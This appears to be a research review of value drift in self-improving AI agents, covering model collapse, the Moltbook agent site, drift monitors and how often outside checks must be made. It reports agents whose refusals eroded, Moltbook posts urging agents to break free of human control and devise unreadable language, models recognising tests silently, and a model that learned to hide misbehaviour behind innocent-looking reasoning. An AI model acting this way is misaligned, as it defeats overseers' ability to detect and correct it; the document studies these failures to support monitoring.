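Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents that continuously improves itself in complete isolation from human correction inevitably becomes less safe. They start from the fact that an isolated system can't gain information about what people want, then describe how it could lose the information it had.

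### Copies of copies

Wang and colleagues represent the human safety standard as a reference distribution, π*, which gives every possible text the probability it ought to have. The argument assumes only that π* exists, so nobody has to write it down. They measure a system's distance from π* by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each text's probability under π* by its probability under the system, take the logarithm, and average the results using the probabilities in π*. Suppose the standard is to refuse a certain request 99% of the time. The divergence is zero for a system that does the same, about 0.07 for one that refuses 90% of the time, and about 0.64 for one that refuses half the time.

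In each round, the agents generate N texts, perhaps filter them by a rule of their own, and adjust their weights to make those texts as probable as possible. Isolation means that the next state depends on the current state and on chance, with no further contact with π*. The history is therefore a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before:

π* → initial state → first dataset → next state → second dataset → ...

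The data processing inequality then applies:

I(π*; next state) ≤ I(π*; current state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about π*. A photocopy of a photocopy can't contain more information about the original page than the first photocopy does.

For example, suppose developers were equally likely to want cautious or bold answers, and the system starts with a correct note of which they wanted. The note contains 1 bit of information. If each round has a 5% chance of reversing the note, 0.71 bits remain after one round and 0.09 after ten. If nothing ever reverses it, the full bit remains. The inequality rules out a gain in information, but it allows both of these outcomes, so it doesn't imply a loss.

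### How rare behaviours disappear

The loss comes from finite samples. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of a system's texts, the chance that a dataset of N texts contains no example of it is (1 − p)^N. Suppose a customer service model tells people who mention chest pain to call an ambulance, and this happens in one text in 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing no example. That chance rises to 90% if the behaviour appears in one text in 100,000, and falls below 0.01% if it appears in one in 1,000.

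A model may keep a behaviour even if one dataset contains no example of it. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that if the data contain neither the behaviour nor anything similar, its expected probability falls from P to at most (1 − η)P + r, where η is a fixed fraction and r is a leftover term. If η is 0.2 and r is zero, ten such rounds reduce a probability of one in 10,000 to at most about one in 93,000. But if r is 0.00002, the probability can stay at one in 10,000 indefinitely.

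Which habits a model keeps also depends on which cases it treats as similar. Training on its own advice to call an ambulance for a suspected stroke could help it keep giving that advice for chest pain. A model that has learned a general rule about emergencies needs fewer examples of each kind to maintain these habits than one that has learned each response separately.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how fast items disappear without such generalisation. In their simplest case, each item is like a word that a model can produce only if it appears in the training data. Each model copies the word frequencies in its data, then generates a dataset of the same size to train the next model. If a word appeared λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k).

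| Times the word appeared originally | Minimum chance of surviving 10 generations | Minimum chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Common words last a long time, though in this model every word but one eventually disappears. A word's expected frequency stays the same, because the words that disappear make room for others to spread. Sampling is as likely to eliminate a rare harmful behaviour as an equally rare safe one. A system becomes more dangerous only if its safety depends on rare behaviours or something other than sampling favours harmful ones.

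### Does safety have to decline?

The theorem on growing divergence applies only at a stage when the standard gives a safe behaviour a substantial probability but the system produces it, or anything similar, roughly once per dataset or less. A system at this stage has already moved away from the standard. One that follows the standard closely and generates large datasets may never reach it. Even at this stage, the theorem gives no rate of decline, and its corollary is only that isolated systems "typically" move towards worse safety, although the paper's title uses the word "always".

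An isolated system can also keep a copy of its original standard. An unchanged copy loses no information, though the copy and the procedure that uses it need protection. In one of the remedies of this kind that Wang and colleagues propose, the agents periodically compare themselves with the original base model and return to an earlier version if they have moved too far. This adds no new information from people, so a system that did it automatically would still be isolated. It could keep improving within a fixed distance of where it started, which is close to the combination that Wang and colleagues call impossible.

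KL divergence is also a poor guide to harm, because it weights behaviours by how often they should occur under the standard. Suppose the advice about chest pain falls from one text in 10,000 to one in 100,000. This adds about 0.00014 to the divergence. If the model should begin half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", but now uses "Hello" 60% of the time, this adds about 0.02, nearly 150 times as much.

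### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that models decay when they learn from one another's output, an effect they call model collapse. A model first loses the rare parts of its original data, and later its output may become nearly uniform. They attribute this to sampling, to models that can't represent the data exactly, and to training methods that don't find the best fit.

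They tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model, using text from Wikipedia. Each generation started from the same kind of pre-trained model and was trained on text generated by the previous one. Performance on the original test text got worse when no original training text remained, but only slightly worse when a random 10% was kept. Li and colleagues point out that the second series also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, but also made errors that the first model would never have made.

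In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) changed one feature of this design. They kept the original data and added each new model's output to it, instead of replacing the data each round. They trained small language models, of up to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The error rose from round to round when they replaced the data, but stayed the same or fell when they accumulated it.

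They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy data. If each round's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the output is added to the earlier data, the output of round i is only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows approximate errors relative to a model trained on the original data alone.

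| What each model trains on | First model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output, in a dataset of fixed size | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest output, in a dataset that grows each round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all later output | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The middle row shows that more data isn't enough if all of it comes from the latest model. In the bottom row, no new outside information arrives either, but the original data stays in the training set. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each update uses only the latest dataset.

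Accumulating data doesn't always prevent degradation. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models can still degrade if they train on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that, in a linear model, even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the bound, because a bounded error need not shrink. However, *Position* (2025), a review of the dispute, explains that the share of real data can shrink towards 0% without causing collapse, as long as nobody discards the real data.

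These results measure only how well models reproduce their original data, including any bad values in it.

### Losing alignment and losing the ability to notice

Shumailov and colleagues could measure the damage because they still had the original test text. A fully collapsed model writes the same text every time, so it predicts its own output perfectly and would appear to be the best model in the series if judged on that output alone.

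A system's alignment and its ability to check that alignment can fail independently. A purchasing agent that comes to favour speed over cost can still discover this if its original instruction to minimise cost survives in a file. An agent that loses the file but keeps buying the cheapest goods hasn't drifted, though it can no longer confirm this.

The data processing inequality limits the information a system has for detecting drift, but not the drift itself. A system could retain all its information about the standard and still do the opposite of what the standard requires. It could also become better aligned while isolated, by starting to follow an instruction it had stored but ignored.

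In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) show that alignment can get worse while the original information survives. They had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model spend three rounds solving software problems and saving summaries of its successful strategies, then gave it requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the summaries and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so deleting the summaries would restore the original behaviour.

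### Was Moltbook isolated?

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They describe agents joining an invented religion called Crustafarianism, applauding a call to "break the shackles" of human control, and proposing a compressed language that people would struggle to read. They treat the site as a closed community and attribute the behaviour to isolation.

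But Moltbook was far from a closed system. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that people wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs and personality, and could post through agents' accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts, since agents on the site normally woke at regular intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% irregularly enough to suggest human involvement.

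The account that founded Crustafarianism was in the irregular group. WinWard, which posted the call to break the shackles, was one of four accounts that produced 32% of all comments on the site. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a coordinated script. Timing is indirect evidence, and Ning Li found that neither the content of posts nor the details of an account's owner predicted timing. Still, isolation is most doubtful in the most striking examples.

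The agents sometimes corrected one another. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a finding that posts proposing actions were more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent published what appeared to be a secret access key, and others advised replacing it. The examples are conversations, not rounds of training, so they don't test the theorem about training on sampled output.

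### Experiments on self-training agents

Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In one version, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and reinforcement learning updated both. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. Each version ran for 20 rounds.

After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, using a method that searches for text that makes a model comply. Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. It rose less in the version with memory. Truthfulness on a standard test of 817 questions fell in both versions, but faster with memory.

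The decline is real, but it is weak evidence for the theory. The theorem concerns models that imitate samples of their own output, but one version of the experiment used rewards and the other used stored notes. The agents were also easy to attack from the start, with an initial score of 3.6. No comparison group trained for 20 rounds with human correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. *SEABench* (2026) notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

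Shao and colleagues found similar declines in other systems. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a single model invent coding problems and then solve them. Every model trained this way became less safe, and in a 200-step run the decline was gradual. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding phishing sites. *SEABench* argues that comparing agents before and after self-training doesn't establish which failures the training caused and which came from chance or something else.

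By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improved models' reasoning without making them less safe. Further training on narrow tasks therefore doesn't always erode safety, even when the reward doesn't measure it.

Self-training can also aim at safety directly. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a model attacks itself and learns to resist the attacks. It also revisits past failures, which keeps rare ones from dropping out of the training data. This helps only with failures that the scoring method recognises. If the scorer changes along with the model, a fall in recorded failures may not mean that the model has improved. Gong and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell a failure that training has corrected from one that current tests no longer detect.

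## What must an outside reference contain?

A system that has lost information about its intended goal can't recover that information by studying its own record, so someone has to supply it from outside. But not all outside information is useful. A second copy of a purchasing agent's log wouldn't help anyone determine whether the agent has drifted, but one sentence from its operator about the intended goal might.

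### The exact requirement

According to Li and colleagues, a monitor that reads both the internal record σ and the added information Z can be right in every case exactly when no two possible runs share the same σ and Z but differ in whether drift has occurred. If such a pair exists, the monitor fails for the same reason as one that reads σ alone. If there is no such pair, each combination of σ and Z has only one correct verdict, so a correct monitor exists in principle, provided that someone can obtain Z.

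Under this condition, an outside reference only has to separate the right runs, however much or little information it contains. In the alias example, a trusted yes-or-no answer about whether the alias leads to the intended service is enough. A long manual would not help if both services run the same software.

Z also has to be hard to fake. If an attacker can forge the certificate that states which service the alias leads to, the alias could lead to the wrong service while the certificate names the right one, and the two runs would again look the same. The same problem arises if a purchasing agent gets an email, apparently from its operator, telling it to favour speed over cost. A second email confirming the first is no help if the same impostor could have sent both, but a call to the operator's usual number is much better evidence.

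### Recovering the goal without the rest

As in the two-number example, a monitor doesn't need to recover a system's whole state. In 2010, Fernando, Trinh and Jennings introduced functional observability, which is weaker than observability because it concerns only a chosen target. The target is z = Fx, where the matrix F picks out the combinations of hidden numbers that matter. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) shows that this property is necessary and sufficient for working out the target from the outputs.

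To apply the test, add the rows of F to the observability matrix O. The outputs determine the target if and only if the rank stays the same. For example, suppose a system has three fixed hidden numbers, v, r and w, and its instruments read v + w and w. O has rank 2, so the system isn't observable, and nobody can work out r from the readings. But v is the first reading minus the second.

Nobody can yet run this test on a language model. Choosing F requires knowing which combination of the model's internal quantities makes up its goal, and nobody knows that.

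In the two-number example, the target is v, and the system measures only its gap from the internal standard, r. The table shows what a monitor gains from each extra reading, ignoring noise.

| Reading added to the gap | What the monitor can then recover |
|---|---|
| The gap again, from a better instrument | Still only the gap |
| v | v |
| r | v, by adding r to the gap |
| v + r | v, as half the total of the two readings |
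| v + b, where b is an unknown constant error | The change in v since the first such reading |
| v − h, where h is a human rater's standard, which also moves | v relative to the rater's present standard |

An operator can therefore estimate v by checking only the standard, which is easier to check than a network's goals because it is written down. With the same noise as before, one measurement of r after 100 steps cuts the variance of v from 0.50 to about 0.017, while a direct measurement of v would cut it to 0.0098. This method works only if the system measures the gap correctly, which it won't if it has come to interpret the standard differently.

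Whether the last reading in the table is good enough depends on who the rater is. If the rater is the principal, h is the intended goal and v − h is exactly the drift. If the rater's job is to apply a fixed rule, any change in h is an error that the monitor can't distinguish from a change in v.

### What different references can show

In practice, an operator has several possible sources of information. Each can reveal some changes and will miss others.

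| Reference | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on fixed items | A change in how a system or its evaluator judges those items | Changes on other kinds of item, and changes in what people want |
| An earlier version of the system | Changes since someone saved that version | Faults it already had, and whether anyone authorised the changes |
| Real outcomes | False beliefs, and failure by a chosen measure | Whether the measure is the right one |
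| Independently built models | Errors that the models don't share | Errors that they do share |
| Authenticated facts | Who sent an instruction, or what a name refers to | Anything else |
| Readings of activations | Internal changes that don't show in behaviour | Whether those changes matter |

Real outcomes need a measure of success, even though they seem the most objective reference. Suppose a purchasing agent starts paying £80 extra for deliveries that arrive two days sooner. The invoices and delivery dates don't show whether this is drift. If the operator says that each day's delay costs the business £50, the faster delivery is worth £100 and the extra payment makes sense. It wouldn't make sense at £20 a day, because the faster delivery would be worth only £40. The useful outside information is the operator's figure, and the outcomes are needed only to apply it.

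Activation readings provide additional measurements of the system's state, but they too contain no information about what its operator wants. They become useful for detecting value drift only after someone links them to examples of good and bad behaviour.

### Frozen human labels

*Who Drifted* uses human labels to find out whether a fall in scores comes from the system or from the model that judges it. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside some answers, called anchors, that people have already rated. The current judge then rescores one anchor after every few new answers. Changes in the system can't affect the anchors or their human ratings, so if the judge's scores move relative to those ratings, the judge must have changed.

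One alarm monitors the scores of new answers and another monitors the anchors. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set waiting period after the other, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the new-answer alarm goes off, the verdict is that the system got worse.

The anchor alarm works like a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, on each rescored anchor, that the judge has changed. The alarm sounds if the gambler's money reaches £100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. The main experiment ran ten such gamblers, one for each direction of change on each of five rating scales, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however often the operator looked. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every rescored anchor, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

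The experimenters replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

The alarm about the system responds only to falling scores, so the more lenient judge couldn't have triggered it. A stricter prompt for the judge was therefore a better test of whether the method identifies the right cause. With assistant answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 91 of 120 streams with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 110 with a waiting period of 300. With summaries, where the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the figures were 115 and 120.

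In half of those 120 streams, however, the system had also got worse. The method still reports only a change in the judge, because the other alarm depends on the judge and is unreliable once the judge has changed. This result means that the operator needs to repair or recalibrate the judge before drawing conclusions about the system.

In the two-number example, anchors measure r. An operator could set aside 200 past purchasing decisions, record a verdict on each, and have the agent's evaluator regularly rescore some of them. If the evaluator had come to prefer speed to low cost, its scores would move away from those verdicts. Anchors are still limited by what they cover. *Who Drifted* pools its anchors across topics, so it could easily miss a judge that had changed only on questions about code.

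### Errors that cancel

Comparing a system with an earlier version doesn't require a perfect judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's errors cancel if they are the same for both versions. For example, if a judge wrongly marks down 5% of all answers from each version, the difference between their scores stays the same. The table shows this case as the reading v + b, where b is the judge's constant error.

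Not all consistent errors cancel, though. Kaplan found that one of the judges, which checked medical advice, recognised only 77% of answers already known to be harmful. If the true share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 60%, such a judge would report a rise from 7.7% to 46.2%, or 38.5 points instead of 50. Kaplan acknowledges that a judge would miss a change entirely if it involved only kinds of harmful answer that the judge never recognises.

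To test the method, Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources or influence than its task required. Kaplan compared the results with those from a version trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from that of further training. The questions could reliably detect a shift of about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

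Such a shift may not show up in the combined score. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice lowered the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but it lowered the score for the questions about resources and influence by about 18 points.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. The table shows how much less often it gave aligned answers than the version trained on correct advice. The last column shows a measure of power-seeking read from its activations, as a share of the shift produced by entirely harmful training data.

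| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

A tester who left reasoning on would have seen almost no change in the model trained on 75% harmful advice. The model's reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it wasn't reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then concealing it. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, removed most of the drift at the 75% level. Kaplan suggests that training without written reasoning may mainly change how the model answers directly, or that reasoning may let its earlier safety training take effect.

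Users might never encounter this drift if the model always reasoned before answering, but operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A reference therefore has to cover every setting in which they use the system.

The activation readings revealed a change that did not show up in the answers, but they also responded to harmless changes. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading without making the answers less aligned, and adding harmful advice then moved it about half as far. On some readings, two training runs on the same data could also differ by about 20% of the full shift. A large change in activations is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it is not by itself evidence of value drift.

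### Checking the part that changed

A reference can also fail because it checks the wrong part of the system. In Tallam's experiment, 68% of the change in the agent's decisive style remained after the return to its original character file. An operator who only compared the file with an approved copy would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

Tallam divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its description of itself, its memories, and any changes it makes to its own weights. The description is easy to read and restore. People can read the memories but can't easily tell how much each one affects decisions. Changes to the weights are the hardest to interpret and can alter how the model understands everything else. This ranking is Tallam's judgment rather than a measurement, but it implies that checking the most readable layer could falsely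 reassure operators. Tallam also warns that if operators check only some layers, the pressure for change may move to the others.

A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with its earlier ones. The monitor in *From Admission to Invariants* that caught drift within permitted actions keeps a fixed profile of the agent's early tool use and of the length of the chains through which it delegated tasks. The usual alternative is to compare the agent with its own recent history, which gradually comes to include the new behaviour. In one simulation, an agent moved from mostly reading data to mostly writing and sending it. The score based on recent history rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 as the new habits became part of the comparison.

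The experiment doesn't show that the fixed profile was better overall. Its score in that simulation ended lower, at 0.217, though the two scores aren't on the same scale. The profile did best when the agent began to delegate tasks through longer chains, but the rival method didn't measure chain length. The profile also can't show why the agent changed, since an agent will send more messages if its operator asks it to. An agent that sends the usual number of messages to the wrong people will still match its profile.

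### When human standards move

Labels can become outdated as an operator's needs change. The operator could ask people for new ones, but those people's standards may have changed too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can choose the better answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad.

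The researchers used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, this share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in all 14.

A change in who was voting doesn't explain this, because individual voters whom the researchers could track by network address became harsher over time. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder questions could explain part of the rise, and the data didn't include their text. But adjusting for the questions' language, subject and difficulty reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month.

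Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the shared change. For each of 18 models, they used votes on pairs that didn't include that model to estimate the monthly change, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse.

This correction works only if the comparison models stayed the same. If every model had declined at the same rate, subtracting the shared trend would have hidden the decline. Using fixed versions makes a shared decline unlikely, though a provider can still run a fixed version with different settings.

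Judgments about which answer was better were steadier. In 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Asking raters to compare two answers can therefore avoid some drift in their standards, but a comparison won't show that both answers have become worse by the same amount.

Correcting for a change in human standards is sometimes wrong. If people now need more from AI systems, the 2023 standard is out of date. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting results by both a fixed standard and the current one. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether an operator deliberately raised the standard, which would be an authorised revision, or a hired rater gradually became stricter, which would not.

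Even with a stable standard, people can make a check worse. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Reviewers sometimes miss errors or change correct answers to wrong ones. Operators therefore need to test a human check in the conditions where they will use it.

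### Recognised tests and repeated correction

A reference based on tests is reliable only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and models can often tell when they are being tested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. The model correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who looks for such remarks will therefore miss most cases in which the model recognises a test.

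Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. Kaplan's questions scored an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they seemed like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan also cites research that found reasoning models' behaviour changed only to a limited extent when they said they were being tested. These results concern drift that nobody was trying to hide.

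Santos-Grueiro proved that good test results can't rule out a model that behaves well only in tests, so they don't meet the exact requirement on their own. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use, or reading the model's activations, but didn't test whether either defence works against deliberate hiding.

Repeatedly correcting a system with one detector favours the drift that the detector misses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 updates cause drift, and the detector catches 90 of them. Discarding those 90 leaves 910 updates, of which 10 cause drift, so the share falls from 10% to about 1%. But if the detector always misses the same kinds of drift, running it again will not find the remaining 10.

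Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever another model caught it planning misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The penalised model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests that they never use to choose or correct a system. Once they start correcting failures on those tests, they need new ones.

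### Who may set the standard?

Li and colleagues argue that when an AI system serves human purposes, people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise its goal. They distinguish this authority from the ability to supply information. An agent that asks whether "cheapest" includes delivery costs is clarifying a goal its operator already has. Deciding that speed now matters more than cost would revise the goal, and the agent can't authorise that change merely by having good reasons.

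Li and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after a trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this. They conclude that an institution is responsible for any standard its system states, so it must decide who may set and change those standards.

Li and colleagues' proofs don't establish that this authority has to stay with people. The missing information can come from a sensor, a database or another machine, as long as it distinguishes the runs. They also accept that machines can do much of the checking. People are involved because drift is defined relative to the standard a system's principal has set. Li and colleagues leave society to judge whether that standard is legitimate.

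A critic could also argue that people already delegate authority over goals. For example, parents who leave money in trust for a child may let the trustees decide what counts as the child's welfare. Li and colleagues describe authority as a standing that institutions confer, so an institution could confer it on an AI system. It might have good reason to if the system followed the institution's considered wishes more consistently than its staff did. Li and colleagues could answer that the authority would still be traceable to the people who granted it. But a goal that the system had rewritten a thousand times under a single grant would also be traceable to those people, so traceability is a weak form of human control.

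This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every revision, but a less convincing one for letting a system revise its own standard without limit. Every change the system made would then be authorised, so by definition it could never drift, even if its values got worse. If the operator instead sets limits, such as letting the agent trade cost against speed but never exceed its budget, a change that breaks those limits still counts as drift. To detect it, a monitor needs information about the limits that the agent can't rewrite.

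## How often must the outside reference be consulted?

Even a perfect reading of an agent's values goes out of date, so an operator has to keep taking new readings. How often depends on how the values drift. A purchasing agent's preference for speed might wander at random, grow faster as it gets larger, or change suddenly after an update.

### Drift that wanders

In the two-number model, the value v and the internal standard r each take small random steps, and the system measures only the gap between them. Suppose the operator wants to keep the standard deviation of the uncertainty about v within 0.5, a variance of 0.25. An exact outside reading of v resets the variance to zero. Without self-monitoring, the variance then grows by 0.01 per step, so the operator needs another reading after 25 steps. With self-monitoring, it grows by about 0.005 per step, so the next reading can wait about 50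 steps. Self-monitoring therefore roughly halves the number of outside checks, but the operator must keep making them because the variance still grows between readings.

The outside reference must be consulted more often if v and r tend to move together. The interval between consultations falls from 50 steps when their pushes are independent to 33 when the pushes have a correlation of 0.5, and to 25 when they are identical.

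Human raters make errors too. If a rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading only halves the variance of the estimate of v, from 0.25 to 0.125, and the operator needs a new reading about every 25 steps even with self-monitoring. Just before each check, the estimate's standard deviation is back up to 0.5, so there is still about a 5% chance that the estimate is off by more than 1.

### Drift that feeds on itself

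Suppose an agent that has come to favour speed writes notes praising fast suppliers, later reads those notes, and favours speed even more. In the simplest model of this feedback, each step multiplies v by a and adds a random push. If a is 1.1, any displacement doubles in about 7.3 steps.

The table gives the longest interval between outside checks for different tolerances, assuming exact readings of v and the gap. In the last two columns, v and r both grow by 10% per step.

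| Tolerated standard deviation of v | Wandering, no self-monitoring | Wandering, with self-monitoring | Growing, no self-monitoring | Growing, with self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 steps | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 16 | 19 |

With wandering drift, an operator who can tolerate twice the error can wait four times as long between checks against the outside reference. With growing drift, doubling a tolerance that is already large adds only about seven steps to that interval, because the error doubles in about that time. Self-monitoring also lengthens the interval less when drift is growing, adding about three steps rather than doubling it as it does with wandering drift.

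These figures assume that each check measures v exactly, but many real checks give only a yes or a no. Under the data-rate theorem, keeping drift within bounds requires at least log₂ a bits of information per step for each direction in which the drift grows. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. When a is 1.1, the minimum is about 0.14 bits per step, or one yes-or-no answer every 7.3 steps, because the range of possible values doubles in that time and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve it.

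Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which the state is multiplied by 1.5 at each step and then pushed by up to 0.5 in either direction. The state starts between −2 and 2, and an observer reports only whether it is positive. If it is, the next state will be between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it back to between −2 and 2. Adding 1.5 does the same for negative states, so one bit per step keeps the state in this range forever.

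The theorem gives the rate of checking that keeps the drift finite, but the drift may still be large. Suppose the growth factor is 1.1, pushes are at most 0.1, and each check shows whether v is above the monitor's current estimate. With a check at every step, the error right after each check settles at no more than 0.11. This limit rises to 0.87 with a check every four steps and to 18.5 with one every seven. With a check every eight steps, the error can grow without limit.

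Pushes of unlimited size make the problem harder, because a single huge push can take the state outside the range that the questions cover. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that one bit per step is still enough for any growth factor below 2. Most of the questions are only about the state's sign, but an occasional one checks whether the state is still within its expected range. If it isn't, the controller widens the range until it finds the state again. Similarly, an operator who usually asks about an agent's cost and speed could occasionally ask whether the agent is doing something entirely unexpected.

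Self-monitoring may not reduce this minimum at all. If v and r both grow by 10% per step, measuring the gap leaves their sum unknown, and the sum also grows by 10%. The outside reference must still supply 0.14 bits per step, the same as for v without self-monitoring. Self-monitoring is more useful if v grows but r only wanders. Because v and r then move in different ways, the system passes the rank test, and a monitor that knows the growth rate can estimate v from the gap alone.

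The bits also have to be reliable. Engineers usually measure a noisy channel by its Shannon capacity, the rate at which it can carry information with very few errors if the receiver can wait. Sahai and Mitter showed that this isn't enough for growing drift, because the drift keeps growing during the wait. Nair (2011), in *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation*, derived the condition for guaranteeing that an estimate's error never exceeds some bound, which depends on how much information gets through with no possibility of error. A rater who might wrongly say either yes or no, however rarely, supplies no such information. They can help keep the error small on average, but can't guarantee a limit on it.

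All these results are for linear systems. Kawan and Yüksel explain that in nonlinear systems, keeping a state near one point and keeping it within bounds everywhere are fundamentally different problems. A growth rate measured while an agent is close to its intended goal may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens once it is far away.

### Checks at random times

Outside readings don't always arrive on schedule. Some come only when a customer complains or an auditor happens to look at the right file. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied readings that arrive at each step with a fixed probability. For a single number that grows by a factor of a at each step, they proved that the average squared error of the estimate stays finite only if this probability is above 1 − 1/a². If a is 1.1, readings have to arrive on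 more than about 17% of steps. In their own example, a was 1.25 and the threshold was 36%. When readings arrived on 30% of steps in a simulation, the error grew dramatically.

The formula comes from considering long runs without a reading. Each missed reading multiplies the variance by a². If readings arrive with probability λ, the chance of missing one is 1 − λ, so longer runs are less likely but produce a larger variance. The average variance is finite only if a²(1 − λ) is below 1, which means that as runs get longer, their probability falls faster than the variance grows.

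The threshold depends on how the error is averaged. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, showed that the average size of the error, without squaring, stays finite above a lower threshold of 1 − 1/a, about 9% here. Some other ways of averaging give no threshold. If readings arrive on 10% of steps, the typical error may be acceptable while a few very long gaps make the average squared error infinite. The importance of this depends on how bad a rare, very large drift would be, and it could matter a great deal for an agent that controls a company's payments.

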